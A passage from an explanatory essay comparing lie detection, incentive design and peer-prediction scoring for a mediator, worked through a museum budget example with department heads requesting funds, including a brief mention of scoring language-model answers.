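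*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies a similar idea to answers from language models. A third model uses examples of how two models answered earlier questions to estimate the probability of the second model's answer to a new question. The score depends on how much the first model's answer changes that estimate. For example, if including the first answer doubled the probability from 10% to 20%, the score would be ln 2, or about 0.69.

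These methods could help the museum with matters that several people have observed independently, such as the state of the roof, but not with the lighting quote, because only the head of exhibitions has seen it. They could discourage someone from mentioning a fact that nobody else knows, such as the closure of the two partner schools, since that fact wouldn't help predict anyone else's answer. They could also give good scores to people who share the same mistake.

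Four department heads are also too few for Prelec's original method, which needs a large group, although *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) cites a later version for small populations. The reward has to be large enough to matter, since a few dollars for a good score won't deter someone who stands to gain $20,000 by lying.

### What each approach needs to know

Unlike a detector, a mediator that relies on incentives doesn't have to work out whether a particular person is lying, but it does need other information.

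| Approach | What the mediator needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting lies | Signs or outside evidence that a statement is false and the speaker knows it | It misses lies and accuses honest people |
| Making honesty the best policy | What participants might want, and what they believe about one another | Wrong assumptions make lying profitable, and even a good plan may block useful deals |
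| Settling first | A deal that both sides can fall back on | Gains from earlier lies remain |
| Peer prediction | Several people with independent knowledge of the same thing | People coordinate their answers or share a mistake |

With incentives, the mediator doesn't have to accuse anyone, which is a clear advantage for honest participants. But failed incentives can be harder to notice than false accusations, which give the accused person a reason to complain. A rule that accidentally rewards lying may lead to a bad decision even though the discussion stays calm.

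The two approaches can also support each other, since the risk of being caught gives people a reason to be honest. Suppose the head of exhibitions can honestly ask for $40,000 or lie and ask for $60,000, and the museum cancels the whole request if it catches a lie. If she cares only about the average amount she gets, lying gets her less than honesty once the museum checks more than a third of requests against the supplier's quote.

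The museum could instead cancel any request that a text classifier flagged. If the classifier were 74.4% accurate on both lies and honest messages, as assumed earlier, the department head would expect about $29,800 from honesty and $15,400 from lying. Even this mediocre classifier would deter her from lying, but it would also cancel about a quarter of honest requests. Checking a third of the quotes, by contrast, would require little from honest department heads beyond the time to find the quotes.
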